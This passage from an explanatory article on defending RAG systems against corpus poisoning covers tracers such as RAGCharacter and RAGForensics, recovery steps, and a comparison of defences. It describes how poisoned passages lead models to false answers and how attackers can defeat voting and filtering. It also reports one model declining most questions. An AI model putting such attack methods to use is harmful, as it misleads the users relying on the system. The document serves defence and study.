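*TriShieldRAG* calls agreement "anti-correlated" with correctness, which overstates the result. Agreement was almost as high when no documents were poisoned as when all of them were, so an operator can't use it to distinguish the two situations. When there was no attack, the retry discarded a genuine document for 11 of 100 questions, mostly because the models had phrased the same answer differently.

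RobustRAG's vote looks similar but gives each voter different evidence. *TriShieldRAG* concludes that separating the passages matters more than using models from different companies.

### Tracing a false answer to its source

If somebody notices a false answer, the operator needs to find the text that caused it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a tracer that tries to identify the exact words responsible by rerunning the model with parts of the original prompt hidden.

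To trace a false answer, the system must already have logged the question, the passages given to the model, the full prompt and the answer. If a customer complains about "10 days", the tracer finds the highest-ranked passage containing those words, hides those words and reruns the prompt. If the model stops giving the false answer, the search can end. Otherwise the tracer hides up to five passages in turn, then sentences within the most influential passage, then phrases, and finally shortens the most influential phrase to as few as four characters. It can repeat the process up to three times.

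The tracer needs the logs, because without a record of the original passages the operator would have to guess what text the model was given. It must also be able to query the same language model, but it doesn't need the model's parameters, so it works with closed models. To clean up afterwards, the operator also needs write access to the corpus and the index.

Cui and Liu tested five attacks on six models and measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the tracer marks too much text or misses some of the planted text. Depending on the attack, the average F1 across models ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. Earlier tracers that mark whole passages scored at most 0.34. Versions that Cui and Liu adapted to mark shorter spans, which are a fairer comparison, scored 0.25 to 0.82.

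The high scores probably depend heavily on string matching. On Natural Questions, marking an entire black-box PoisonedRAG passage gave only about 7% overlap with the reference marking. This suggests that the reference marks little more than the false answer, which the tracer looks for first. String matching would fail against an attack like InceptionRAG, which never states the false answer in the corpus.

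The scores also cover only answers that matched a planted claim. For most models, 25% to 48% of answers on MS-MARCO matched none, so this method could not trace them. GPT-5 mini, the most cautious model in the test, declined to answer 88% to 97% of the questions and repeated a planted answer for 3% to 10%.

Hiding a passage reveals less when several passages contain the same claim. If five planted passages all contain "10 days" and the tracer hides one, the other four can still produce the false answer, so the hidden passage appears to have had no effect. RAGForensics, an earlier tracer that Cui and Liu describe, instead uses a language model to identify which of the top-ranked texts support the false answer. It removes those texts and retrieves again, stopping when the model classifies every text in the new top-k as genuine. This is better suited to finding the rest of a group, but it depends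 on the model recognising the poison.

### Why one deletion may not be enough

Deleting the passage the tracer finds may change little. If the attacker planted ten passages and the system retrieves five, another planted passage moves up to replace the deleted one. Overlapping chunks can also leave part of the same document in the index. Removing only the words "10 days" from a CorruptRAG passage would leave the claim that documents giving 30 days are outdated.

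Cui and Liu warn that their results apply to the logged prompt and may not hold once the system retrieves or indexes the documents again. The operator therefore has to ask the original question again after the cleanup, along with several rewordings.

Some copies lie outside the corpus. Many systems cache answers to common questions to save time, and *TriShieldRAG* notes that a poisoned answer in such a cache outlasts the document that caused it. A connector may restore a deleted passage the same night if the original source still contains it. The false answer may also remain in an employee's memo or an agent's memory, where the system can retrieve it again.

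For the returns policy, a careful recovery would go roughly like this:

1. Pause the connector and move the suspicious passage to a holding area, keeping a copy as evidence.
2. Use the change log to find everything else that the same account or source added, and restore any page that it edited or deleted.
3. Remove every chunk of the affected documents from the index, and clear cached answers about returns.
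4. Use the retrieval log to find which answers relied on those documents, then check the memos and agent memories that came from them.
5. Correct the source before turning the connector back on, and ask the original question again.

Tracing can't reveal a missing document. If the attacker deleted the returns page and the model then guessed wrongly, every passage in the prompt may be genuine. Cui and Liu also exclude tampering with the underlying infrastructure, which would include forged embeddings. An edited page is easier to deal with, because the tracer would point to the official page and its version history would show the change from 30 to 10.

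### Does the poison have to be rare or unusual?

Most of these methods rely on genuine evidence outweighing the poison, the poison looking different from genuine text, or both.

| Method | Does poison have to be a minority? | Does poison have to look unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Yes, among passages that answer the question | No |
| RAGuard | Partly, because enough genuine texts must remain after filtering | Yes |
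| RevPRAG | No | Yes, in the model's activations |
| Cordon-MAS | Yes, when the auditor compares sources | No |
| TriShieldRAG | Yes, for the ranking and the panel | Yes, for the first layer |
| Cui and Liu's tracer | No, although repeated claims make the result less clear | No, but somebody has to notice the false answer |

Whether a defence works depends on the attack. A single CorruptRAG passage looks ordinary but is usually outnumbered, so voting is the better defence if several genuine passages state the answer. Five white-box PoisonedRAG passages can fill the top five results and win any vote, but a filter can look for their altered wording. An attacker can defeat both voting and filtering with five fluent passages that don't copy the question, as the adaptive test of TriShieldRAG showed.

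An attacker with an administrator's stolen account is even harder to defend against, because they could change the return period from 30 to 10 on the returns page, in the customer FAQ and in the staff handbook. Every retrieved passage would then give the same wrong period, and each would come from a genuine document with one altered number. To find the true period, the operator would need a source outside the corpus, such as a backup or the legal department's own copy.
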